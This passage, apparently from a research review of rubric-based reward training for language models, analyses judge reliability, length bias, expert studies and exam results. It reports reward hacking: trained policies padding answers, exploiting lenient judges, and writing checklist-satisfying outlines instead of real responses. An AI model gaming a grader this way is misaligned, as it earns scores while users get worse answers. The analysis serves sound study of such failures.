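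On this scale, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 0.62, the average physician 0.65 and GPT-4.1 0.71. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beats the physician average on three of the seven themes. It does worst on complex responses, scoring 0.45 to the physicians' 0.57. A grader that passed everything would score only slightly below 0.45, although its exact score depends on how often physicians pass those criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against medical and science experts, using 100 prompts and about 3,200 labels in each field. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a 100-point version of the same measure. GPT-4o-mini, the weak training judge, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. These results do not show that the panel is a far better judge than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the two checks used different criteria and answers, and the panel's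 check covered only criteria with positive weights.

Both checks concern single criteria, and neither compares the judges' overall preferences with those of experts. A judge might agree with physicians on whether an answer mentions a referral and whether it repeats itself, but disagree on whether a missing referral is worse than repetition.

Agreement on ordinary answers may also not hold for answers from a policy trained against a judge. The panel's check used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

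*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared the verdicts of two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge. When the untrained model wrote the answers, Doubao-lite marked 27.5 percent of the positively weighted physician criteria as met while DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked the same criteria unmet. After rubric training, that share rose to between 44 and 46 percent. No physician labelled the answers written after training, so nobody knows how often each judge was right.

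### Comparing whole answers without the rubric

In rubric-free judging, a judge reads the prompt and two anonymous answers, then picks the better one or rates both. The judge can penalise any fault it recognises, including those a rubric writer didn't foresee, and can weigh the parts of an answer against each other. Sadler's experienced teachers form a similar overall view before they adjust the criterion scores.

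Judges can favor an answer because of its position, so both studies show the judge every pair in both orders. Mahmoud and colleagues average the two sets of ratings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* counts a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times, and leaves ties and reversals out of the win rate. A win rate calculated this way should be reported with the number of ties, because 30 wins, 20 losses and 250 ties would give 60 percent even though the judge had no stable preference in most pairs.

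In both studies, the rubric-free judge is instructed to consider unnecessary length, so a verdict against a wordy answer partly reflects the prompt. A single overall verdict can also hide a trade-off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly preferred the trained policy's science answers to the starting model's, but it also failed nearly all of those preferred answers for redundancy. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the starting model's answers.

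### Do judges do better with a rubric?

Gunjal and colleagues have evidence against assuming that a rubric-free verdict captures true quality and a rubric score only approximates it. They took 3,027 HealthBench prompts, each with an ideal answer vetted by clinicians, and had OpenAI's o3 model write a worse version of each answer. They kept a version only if manual screening confirmed that it was worse in accuracy, completeness, clarity, safety, specificity, structure or tone. Judge models of several sizes then rated the answers from 1 to 10, either with a rubric for the prompt or with only the prompt and the answer. A judge was correct on a pair if it rated the vetted answer higher.

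The rubric improved accuracy for judges of every size and helped the smallest most. Rubrics written with access to a reference answer worked better than those written without one, but both worked better than no rubric.

The design favors rubrics, however. Many of the edits that Gunjal and colleagues suggested to o3 remove or corrupt content, such as deleting a safety warning or replacing a specific dose with a generality. A judge can more easily notice that a warning is missing when the rubric lists it. None of the suggested edits only adds true but unneeded material to a good answer, a fault that a coverage rubric would miss or even reward. The judges also rated each answer separately on a coarse scale, and giving both answers an 8 counted as a failure. A judge that sees two answers side by side can detect smaller differences.

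The result is still a good reason to be cautious about verdicts from judges without a rubric. Such a judge may not notice that a short, fluent answer lacks an important warning, and so may overrate it relative to a longer answer that has one. This matters whenever these judges prefer a terse starting model to a wordy trained one. The risk is probably smaller with frontier judges, since the rubric helped larger judges less.

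### Length

Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria that check whether something is present, and some judges also seem to give higher scores for length itself. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the response limit during training, coverage in one run fell by 2.8 points with Doubao-lite as the judge, but by only 0.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging the same answers.

One remedy for differences in answer length is to give both models the same token limit at test time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a limit of 2,048 tokens for some comparisons. The answers can still differ in length, and if a model has learned to write long answers, the limit may cut them off before the conclusion.

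OpenAI instead corrects the score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports length-adjusted results for HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, using a procedure from the HealthBench Professional paper. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much the score rises with length, and then fitted a straight line. If $S$ is the raw score out of 100 and $L$ the length of the answer in characters, then

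$$S_{\text{adj}}=S-p\cdot\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

The penalty $p$ is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for its Hard subset, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 0.20 for the consensus criteria. The adjustment changes the order of OpenAI's own models on HealthBench:

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
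| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted one. The tiny penalty for the consensus criteria suggests that extra length adds little to those scores, which makes the criteria a better test of judgment. But all five models have raw consensus scores between 94 and 97, so longer answers also had little room to raise them.

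The length correction assumes a straight line, which can't hold for every length. On HealthBench, it would add 12 points to a blank answer and subtract about 48 from an answer of 10,000 characters. The slope comes from models that were told to write more or less, and a policy trained on rubrics may earn more points per added sentence than they do. The correction also subtracts as much for a paragraph of padding as for a necessary explanation of the same length.

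### Ratings by human experts

An expert who rates whole answers can notice faults and insights that nobody listed, and doesn't share a language model's biases. But expert time is expensive, and experts often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 22.5 percent of HealthBench cases, even though each case asked only whether one answer met one criterion. Disagreement was higher for context seeking (30.0 percent) and emergency referrals (25.8 percent), two themes that depend heavily on judgment.

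Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement, because differences between individual physicians explain only 2.4 percent of the variation in the labels. Differences between criteria explain 15.8 percent, and neither factor explains the remaining 81.8 percent. Better test cases might help a little, since the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a prompt was ambiguous or lacked necessary context. Real medical uncertainty made no difference.

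High agreement between reviewers can also mislead. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports that physicians reviewing its criteria agreed 93.7 percent of the time. But Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was close to zero. Both reviewers approved the same 93.6 percent of the criteria, and two people who each approved about 97 percent at random would agree about as often. The physicians also graded model answers in the same session as their rubric review. Experts who have just read a checklist may well look for its items, which makes their grades a weaker test of qualities it leaves out.

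### Exams with fixed answers

Exams avoid most of the problems with judges because they have an answer key. The common ones in this literature are MedQA, with 1,273 medical questions in the version *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses, and GPQA-Diamond, with 198 graduate-level science questions. If a model's score rises after rubric training, the model has probably become better at recalling or applying knowledge. If the score falls, training may have damaged something. Exam scores are weak evidence of concision, emphasis or appropriate omission, because a model can choose the right option after a page of rambling.

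Scores on small exams are also noisy. For a model that gets 45 percent of GPQA-Diamond right, the 95 percent margin of error from the choice of questions alone is about 7 points either way. Results also vary between training runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared the same two training methods in three pairs of runs and found differences of −3.5, −5.6 and +6.6 points. Gunjal and colleagues run each model ten times with the options shuffled, which reduces the effect of option order but not the error from the choice of questions.

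An exam score can rise because of formatting. Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric writer instructions that include a sample criterion for stating "The final answer is (B)". A model trained on such criteria may learn to choose an option on questions where the starting model stopped without choosing one. Gunjal and colleagues limit this effect by having GPT-4o look for the correct option whenever the answer isn't in the expected format, but GPT-4o can't find a choice that the response doesn't contain.

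## Evidence of gains beyond the rubric: human readers, other subjects and exams

In the fullest human test of rubric training, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write machine learning research plans and asked 25 experts to compare its plans with those of the starting model (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*). The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time. Other evidence of gains beyond the rubric is more mixed and comes mostly from exams and from language models acting as raters.

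### Training a model to plan research

Each training prompt is a research goal based on a published paper. A language model, Llama-4-Maverick, read the paper, picked out up to three insights and described the problem the researchers had faced before each one. It also wrote 15 rubric items listing what any good plan for that problem should do, and Claude 4 Sonnet cut them to 10. One goal is to find an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of its rubric items repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as working without human help, while others add requirements the goal doesn't state, such as a rule for deciding when to stop revising.

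The starting model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and a frozen copy of it acted as the judge. The judge received the rubric and a reference solution, while the policy received only the goal. The judge also had seven general guidelines, which required a plan to handle everything in the rubric item, give specific details, overlook no flaws, justify its choices, avoid needless cost and effort, raise no ethical problems and stay consistent. A plan met a rubric item only if its relevant part broke none of these guidelines, so just mentioning an experiment was not supposed to earn credit.

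In early experiments, training made the plans much longer, so Goel and colleagues penalised any plan over 750 words. They also stopped training early. The judge's scores kept rising, but after about step 120 the scores from Claude 4 Sonnet, which had no part in the reward, stopped keeping pace. Later plans also contained more superfluous detail. The experts rated plans from step 100, so their verdict applies to a short run with a length cap and may not hold for longer training.

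### What the experts preferred

The experts ranged from graduate students to senior practitioners. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in all. Before seeing the rubric, they scored both plans from 1 to 10 for usefulness to an average graduate student carrying out the research, and they were told not to change their scores afterward. After catching one annotator using a language model in a pilot, the team hid instructions in white text that would expose anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot.

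Seventy percent of individual comparisons favored the trained model, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 on the experts' scale, where 6 means a useful plan that is sometimes vague or mistaken and 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes, so the gain is real but moderate.

All three experts favored the trained model on 31 goals and the starting model on 2. A 70 percent preference rate would produce roughly this split. If each expert independently chose the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time, all three would choose it on about 34 goals in 100 and reject it on about 3. The experts therefore agreed that the trained model was usually better, but showed little sign of agreeing on which goals were the exceptions.

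They also compared the plans on five narrower questions, most of which have a close match among the seven training guidelines:

| Question for the experts | Trained plan preferred | Closest training guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% | Handles everything in the item |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% | None |
| Which is the more thorough and robust investigation? | 72.5% | No overlooked flaws |
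| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% | Detailed, specific solution |
| Which has fewer unnecessary steps and less complexity? | 36.4% | Cost and effort efficient |

The gains on requirements and soundness are mostly gains on listed qualities, but they show that human readers noticed the improvement too, so it was not just a quirk of the judge. The preferences on outcomes and overall usefulness are better evidence about unlisted qualities, since no item or guideline asked for either. However, nobody carried out the research, so the experts could only predict how the plans would turn out.

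The experts' judgments were not fully independent of the training criteria. Their instructions for the later rubric-grading step included a list very close to the seven guidelines. They also saw a rubric at the end of each comparison, and with 300 comparisons among 25 people, most had seen several before they finished. They never saw a goal's rubric before judging that goal, but they could have learned from earlier ones what kinds of criteria the rubrics contained.

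### A listed quality that got worse

Unnecessary complexity is the clearest loss in the study, although the rubric covered it by requiring the judge to check cost and effort for every item. The judge seems to have misjudged this criterion, since its efficiency scores rose as training went on while those given by Claude 4 Sonnet fell.

The experts found the trained model's plans more complex and slightly less clear, despite the 750-word limit. Goel and colleagues report that the starting model's plans were simpler but were often vague or broke stated constraints, while the trained model's often included more rigorous evaluation. A plan can stay within the word limit and still propose more experiments than it has room to explain properly. If the trained model fitted more steps into the same space, that would help to explain both of the experts' findings.

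A test with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also suggests that including efficiency in the guidelines did little to keep the model's outputs efficient. One version trained on both the goal-specific items and the seven guidelines, and another trained on the items alone. Three language models preferred the first version overall in 69.1 percent of comparisons but judged it more feasible in only 28.6 percent, even though only the first had an efficiency guideline. The first version trained for 200 steps and the second for 100, so the extra training may account for some of the difference.

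Goel and colleagues argue that scientists using the plans can filter out unnecessary steps. An experienced researcher probably could, but the experts were asked to imagine an average graduate student following the plan. Such a student would want the plan to help them decide which experiments to drop.

### No direct test of insight

The experts answered no question about whether a plan contained an insight. Under the instructions, the novelty and significance of the research goal were not the focus, since the goal came from a published paper. An expert could reward an original idea through the overall score or the predicted outcomes, but nobody could then separate credit for originality from credit for thoroughness.

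The rubrics are connected to insight, because Llama-4-Maverick wrote each goal to test whether another researcher could arrive at the paper's idea, and some of the items describe parts of that idea. A reader may therefore find more good ideas in a plan that meets more of these items. But the rubric writer already had those ideas, so they count as listed content. The judge's instructions allowed different design choices if they were valid, so an unexpected idea need not lose points, but it would earn extra points only by helping to satisfy an existing item.

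The experts rated 84 percent of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. This is a good sign for the rubrics, but it also suggests that most items describe what a competent plan needs rather than what would make it exceptional. A direct test of insight would be to have experts count the useful ideas in each plan that appear in neither the goal nor the rubric. Without such a count, the study supports the claim that training makes plans more thorough and compliant, but leaves open whether it makes them more insightful.

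### Whether language models agreed with the experts

Goel and colleagues also used three language models to compare plans, with instructions similar to those for the experts. On the machine learning test goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the trained model's plan 80.0 percent of the time, GPT-5 62.2 percent and Claude 4 Sonnet 51.8 percent. A developer who used only Claude would have seen a nearly even split and concluded that training made hardly any difference.

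On the goals that the experts had rated, GPT-5 agreed with the experts' majority in 75.3 percent of cases, Gemini in 73.9 percent and Claude in 50.0 percent. A judge could match the higher figures by always choosing the trained plan. If each expert independently favors that plan 70 percent of the time, a majority of three will favor it on about 78 percent of goals. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.44 for GPT-5, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.08 for Claude.

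The models were also much stricter than the experts in judging whether the plans met rubric items, although both groups found an improvement after training. The experts marked 73.8 percent of items as met before training and 79.8 percent after it. On the full test set, the three models marked between 18 and 36 percent as met before training. When most experts considered an item met, each model agreed less than half the time.

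Here, the experts saw an improvement that one judge's preferences did not reflect. The same may have happened in the medical and science studies in which language models preferred the starting model, although the newer judges in those studies may match experts better.

### From one subject to another

Besides the machine learning model, Goel and colleagues trained one on goals from medical papers and another on goals from arXiv preprints in eight quantitative subjects. They tested all three across fields, with the same three language models judging rubric items. Averaging the three judges' scores gives the following percentages of items met:

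| Training goals | Machine learning test | ArXiv test | Medical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.6 | 27.3 | 39.6 |
| Machine learning | 31.4 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| ArXiv | – | 30.6 | 40.9 |
| Medicine | 29.8 | 32.1 | 45.0 |

One cell is blank because the paper prints identical scores for the arXiv-trained model on the machine learning and arXiv tests, probably through a copying error.

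Medical training raised the score on arXiv goals by more than training on arXiv goals did. Goel and colleagues suggest that the arXiv papers, which had not gone through peer review, may be of lower quality. The medical model also trained for 140 steps and the other two for 100, which could have given it an advantage. Medical training helped even in distant subjects, raising scores from 26.4 to 32.6 percent in physics and from 26.0 to 32.4 percent in economics. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, with gains of less than two points on medical goals.

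Memorising medical criteria cannot raise a model's physics score, so the model must have learned something general. Most likely it learned to give specific details and reasons, since all the fields used the same seven guidelines. This shows better skill on new subjects, but it isn't evidence that unlisted qualities improved, because the test rubrics came from the same process and the judges applied the same guidelines. The main weakness also appeared in every field, as the language-model judges rated all three trained models worse than the starting model on cost and effort.

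Comparisons of whole plans were less favorable outside machine learning. On medical goals, GPT-5 preferred the medically trained model in 60.7 percent of comparisons and Gemini in 69.1 percent, but Claude preferred it in only 28.5 percent, even though the rubric score Claude gave the model rose from 38.8 to 43.5 with training. Similarly, on the arXiv goals, Claude's rubric score rose from 24.1 to 27.9, but it preferred the trained model in only 29.3 percent of comparisons. A single judge can therefore find that a model meets more criteria after training and still prefer the plans it wrote before. These results do not prove that the plans got worse, because Claude agreed poorly with the machine learning experts and no experts compared the medical or arXiv plans.

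How much a model gains also seems to depend on how good it was to start with. On machine learning goals, the judges' average rating of whole plans rose from 4.53 to 7.52 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.66 to 7.46 for the larger Qwen model. Goel and colleagues attribute Llama's large improvement to its initial plans being too vague. This fits the covariance argument that training helps unlisted qualities most while there are still many generally poor answers to replace.

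### Other human comparisons

Blind human comparisons of a rubric-trained model with its own starting model seem to be rare. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a smaller study that compared its model with DR Tulu-8B instead of with its starting model. The *DEEPRUBRIC* model writes long research reports and learns from rubrics based on collected evidence. Three evaluators judged each of 30 pairs of reports without knowing which model had written them, and they preferred the *DEEPRUBRIC* model's reports on all three dimensions.

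The margin was largest for factual and evidential support, the dimension that the training rubrics targeted most directly. DR Tulu-8B is a separate research model, so the comparison cannot show how much of the advantage came from rubric training rather than from other differences between the two models. *DEEPRUBRIC* treats the result as a check on the direction of its automatic scores, not as an estimate of the size of the improvement. The result is mild evidence that people like reports from a rubric-trained model, mainly for a quality the rubrics covered.

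There seems to be no expert study comparable to Goel and colleagues' for medical advice, creative writing or other professional work, and no published case in which rubric scores rose while experts' overall ratings stayed flat. Neither absence is very informative, because few groups have asked experts to rate whole answers before and after training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves human studies to future work.

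### Exams in science and medicine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested its science policies on GPQA-Diamond and its medical policies on MedQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. RuscaRL is a related method that shows parts of the rubric to the policy while it writes practice answers, but still uses a sum of criteria as the reward. The last column shows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that scored highest on a rubric out of six attempts.

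| Exam and model | Starting model | Rubric training | RuscaRL | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B | 41.1 | 44.7 | 45.6 | 36.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 42.9 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 31.0 |
| MedQA, Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 62.6 | 62.0 | 59.5 |
| MedQA, Qwen3-8B | 69.0 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 67.8 |

Both kinds of rubric training raised the science scores at both model sizes, but the gains were small. After ordinary rubric training, the 4B model answered about 7 more of the 198 questions correctly, and the 8B model about 14 more. The three runs of the 4B model scored 46.8, 48.0 and 39.4, the last of which is below the starting model's score. The 8B model's results are more encouraging, but the choice of questions alone could still explain much of its gain.

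Medical exam scores fell slightly for the 4B model and barely changed for the 8B model. All three 4B runs scored below the starting model, at 63.2, 61.2 and 63.5 percent, an average drop of about 33 of the 1,273 questions. But the medical models' HealthBench scores rose from 26.1 to 31.9 at 4B and from 31.4 to 36.4 at 8B, so they met more of the rubrics' criteria without getting better at choosing the right answer to a medical question.

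Exam gains are strongest as evidence of skill in the subject the model was trained on. The science training set came from Gunjal and colleagues, who selected its prompts to match the subject categories of GPQA-Diamond. The exam therefore tests familiar subjects with new questions in a new format. Better reasoning about science could also help with judgment, but the exam score doesn't directly show that.

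Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers lowered the exam score by 5.1 points at 4B and 12.0 at 8B. If such answers were enough to teach the science, imitating them should have raised the score, as rubric training did. Practising and receiving rewards therefore appears to have had a different effect from copying. The comparison isn't exact, because one fine-tuned model covered all subjects while each rubric-trained policy specialised in one.

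Gunjal and colleagues also found gains on GPQA-Diamond. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with prompt-specific rubrics, and the resulting policies scored higher than both the base model and its instruction-tuned version. The gain over the instruction-tuned version makes formatting a less likely explanation, because that version had already been trained to answer questions in the expected way.

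Gunjal and colleagues' most quoted figure is a relative improvement of up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond. It compares rubric training with reinforcement learning in which a judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, not with the starting model. For a model that gets around 40 percent of the exam right, 7 percent is less than three points, or about five questions. The rubric writer also had a reference answer, which the judge did not. When Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the reference answer, their best rubric method kept only a small advantage across their tests. Some of the benefit may therefore come from information about the right answer rather than from dividing it into criteria.

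### Preference tests judged by language models

Chat benchmarks can test whole answers to everyday requests and cost less than expert grading. In Arena-Hard, a language model judge compares each answer with a reference response. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that dialogue training with rubrics raised the score from 12.9 to 17.3 for Qwen3-4B and from 19.1 to 24.8 for Qwen3-8B. All three 4B runs improved. These gains go beyond coverage because the judge chose between whole answers. However, dialogue scores on separate criteria for appropriateness fell.

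Supervised fine-tuning scored even higher on Arena-Hard, at 21.6 and 30.6, even though its science exam scores fell. A model can thus become more appealing to a judge while getting worse at hard science questions.

Longer answers may explain some of the gains in preference. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), training on human-written rubrics improved every reported score except the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which fell from 28.2 to 26.9 percent. AlpacaEval has a language model compare whole answers, and the length-controlled version estimates how often a model would win if its answers were no longer than its rival's. The drop is small enough to be noise, but if some of the apparent improvement came from longer answers, this is the score we would expect to improve least.

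### Better scores with shorter answers

Rubric training does not always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for evaluating models with rubrics, includes a small training experiment on following instructions. The experiment used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 criteria each, curated by experts. About four-fifths of the prompts were for training. On the other 81, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30. The average answer shrank by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens.

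The improvement in the rubric score is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.032 indicates, because the p-value doesn't account for how the model was chosen. The reported model was the best of ten checkpoints, and the experiment used the same 81 prompts to choose it and to measure its gain. This favors checkpoints that scored well by luck. A rough calculation from the reported effect size suggests that, if training had changed nothing and ten unrelated checkpoints differed only by chance, the best would appear to gain about 0.02, around half the reported improvement. The actual bias is probably smaller, because checkpoints from the same run resemble one another.

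The shorter answers are harder to explain as luck, since length played no part in choosing the checkpoint. The model may have learned to leave out material nobody had asked for, or it may have dropped explanations that readers would want but the rubrics did not mention. The rubric score can't show which happened, and a lower token count is evidence of concision only if the useful content is still there.

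The type of task may also have encouraged concision. Instructions often restrict an answer's format, length or content, so each extra paragraph risks breaking a restriction, whereas under the medical rubrics it could earn another point. Some of the instruction-following criteria may have limited length directly, which would make concision a listed quality for those prompts. The experiment is therefore a counterexample to the claim that rubric rewards always encourage padding, but it is weak evidence that they improve concision when the rubric does not list it.

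Responses can also be too short. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), models trained to complete checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. For example, an outline of a letter that mentions the complaint, the refund and the deadline can appear to satisfy a checklist that asks for all three, even though the user would still have to write the letter.

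## Medical and science training in which scores rose and overall ratings fell

In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a panel of three frontier models preferred the rubric-trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4 percent. No people rated these answers overall, so both results rest only on language models' judgments.

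### Four training runs

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four separate runs, two on 12,519 medical prompts and two on 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which costs more. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92 percent of verdicts, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science. All four runs otherwise used the same training settings, including a weak KL penalty and a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer.

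*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models wrote the rubrics. Several frontier models propose criteria for each prompt, and another step merges the lists. A model then compares two of the best available answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional, so that strong models don't all get full marks. The medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria. In the health runs by Zhang and colleagues, refining criteria against strong answers delayed the fall in win rate. The RubricHub rubrics had already gone through a similar step, but the reversal still happened.

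### Telling judge error from an incomplete rubric

A policy can gain points because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues look for the judge's mistakes by having the training judge and the panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) score the same answers with the same rubric, so any gap between their scores comes from the judging. They look for what the rubric leaves out by having the panel compare the two models' answers with the rubric and then without it.

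The *exploitation rate* summarises the training judge's mistakes. It is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the judge credits it at one checkpoint but did not credit it 25 steps earlier. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science.

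Part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini may only mean that real improvement had run out. Once a policy stops meeting new criteria, the judge's random errors make up a larger share of whatever it newly credits, even if there are no more of them than before. The panel's own score is easier to interpret. In the medical run it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. (Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal for when to stop, which needs no judge.)

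Judge error also occurred when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. *Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, reports a similar disagreement between judges for a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the score given by GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72 percent, while the score given by Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Both judges were scoring rubric criteria, so these declines are failures on listed qualities and don't show what happened to unlisted ones.

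### The reversal with the stronger judge

The evidence on unlisted qualities comes mainly from the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, where judge error was much smaller. The panel agreed that the trained model met more of the rubric, so its higher score did not come only from one judge's errors. Without the rubric, panel members rated both answers on five qualities and then gave each an overall score. The table shows their average ratings on the medical test prompts, with the changes on HealthBench for comparison.

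| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Starting model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

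The panel, which did not see the rubrics, rated the trained model higher on completeness, the quality closest to what the rubrics reward. But all three members scored it lower overall, GPT-5.4 by 0.94 points, Gemini by 1.39 and Claude by 0.74.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compare the two verdicts on each prompt. They leave out ties, so the tally covers 432 of 500 prompts and gives slightly different percentages. The trained model won when judged with the rubric but lost when judged without it on 304 of the 432.

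The two verdicts in the tally are also only weakly related. The starting model won the rubric-free verdict in 82 percent of the comparisons where the trained model won on the rubric, and in 86 percent of those where the starting model won on the rubric. Keeping only the trained answers that beat the starting model's on the rubric would therefore have barely improved the rubric-free result. On HealthBench the corresponding figures are 49 and 74 percent, so the physicians' criteria do give some indication of which answer the panel prefers overall.

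The overall decline on HealthBench was also only about a quarter as large. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller effects there consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but those criteria can't explain the smaller drop in rubric-free ratings, because the policy never trained on them and the judges who gave those ratings never saw them. Answer length is a more likely explanation. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on the medical test prompts, but only from 2,067 to 3,444 on HealthBench.

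How bad the HealthBench result looks depends heavily on how much a reader minds the extra text. The plain average of the changes in the five qualities is −0.24, the same as the overall change, but without conciseness it is +0.05. On the medical test prompts, the average without conciseness is still negative, at −0.26. By these averages, only the medical test prompts have a clear loss apart from wordiness. The averages don't show how the judges reached their overall scores, because the judges could weigh the qualities as they liked.

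### What a better judge repaired

Switching the training judge from GPT-4o-mini to the stronger GPT-OSS-120B shrank the drop in overall ratings from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. This comparison appears to use GPT-5.4 as the only rubric-free judge, which would explain why the medical figure is 0.95 here and 1.02 in the table. Even in the best of the four runs, which used science data and the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6 percent of rubric-free comparisons.

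Science training had more to gain from a better judge than medical training did. GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked a criterion as met in 19.8 percent of its science verdicts, about twice its rate in medicine, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 5.5 percent.

Answers also grew less under the strong judge. Medical answers grew by a factor of 2.8, compared with 4.1 under the weak judge, and science answers by 1.6, compared with 2.4. But length can't fully explain the fall in overall ratings, because science answers under the weak judge grew less than medical answers under the strong judge, yet their rating fell further. A lenient judge probably does harm in other ways too, for example by crediting vague or inaccurate statements that are on the right topic.

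The remaining problems can't all be blamed on the rubric. The policy learned from GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts, not the panel's, and GPT-OSS-120B still made mistakes. Some of the padding in the final answers may have earned points because of those mistakes. A cleaner test would use the panel as the training judge, but that would be very expensive at 16 answers per prompt.

### A second team gets the same reversal

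Mahmoud and colleagues had enough compute for only one run of each kind, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. The closest thing to a second run is an experiment by Ryu and colleagues at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon, which used the same starting model, rubric collection and rubric-free judge prompt, with a different training judge (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and GPT-5.4 as the evaluator.

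In science the result was almost identical, and the trained model had a win rate of 38.6 percent. In medicine its win rate was only 3.1 percent. Its overall medical rating fell from 4.94 to 3.29. Conciseness fell from 5.58 to 1.14, close to the bottom of the scale, while completeness rose by 0.51.

The average medical answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. At four to five characters per token, that is close to the 2,000-token limit, so many answers were probably cut off by the limit. In one published example, the trained model is asked whether allergies cause coughing. It gives reasonable advice, signs off as "Qwen", adds a list of emergency symptoms, signs off again, and then explains allergies from the beginning under the heading "Detailed Information". It later starts another section, on medication.

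Repeating a point can't earn credit for the same criterion twice, but each restart gives the policy another chance to mention something it had missed. The policy doesn't have the rubric while it writes, so if it can't predict which facts are listed, including every plausible one is a good strategy as long as the extra ones don't lower the score.

A published science example shows how extra text can add errors. The question asks for the work done by a force around a circle. The trained model correctly calculates 2π, then adds a verification step that wrongly claims the force is conservative, which would make the work zero. The model's response mentions this conflict but explains it away and keeps 2π as the answer. The final answer is correct, but the added step could teach a student something false about the force.

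These runs make it unlikely that the reversal was an accident of one training run. Both teams measured it on the same 7-billion-parameter model, so we don't know whether it would happen with a stronger starting model. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained larger policies, but used them only to test for judge error. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes per paragraph, so its extra paragraphs would do less harm.

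### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from an imbalance in the rubrics. In the 12,956 criteria they classified, presence-based criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight and absence-based criteria carried 8.6 percent. During the medical run with the stronger judge, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

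The last column below is each category's weight multiplied by its change, which shows roughly how much each category contributed to the gain in the score.

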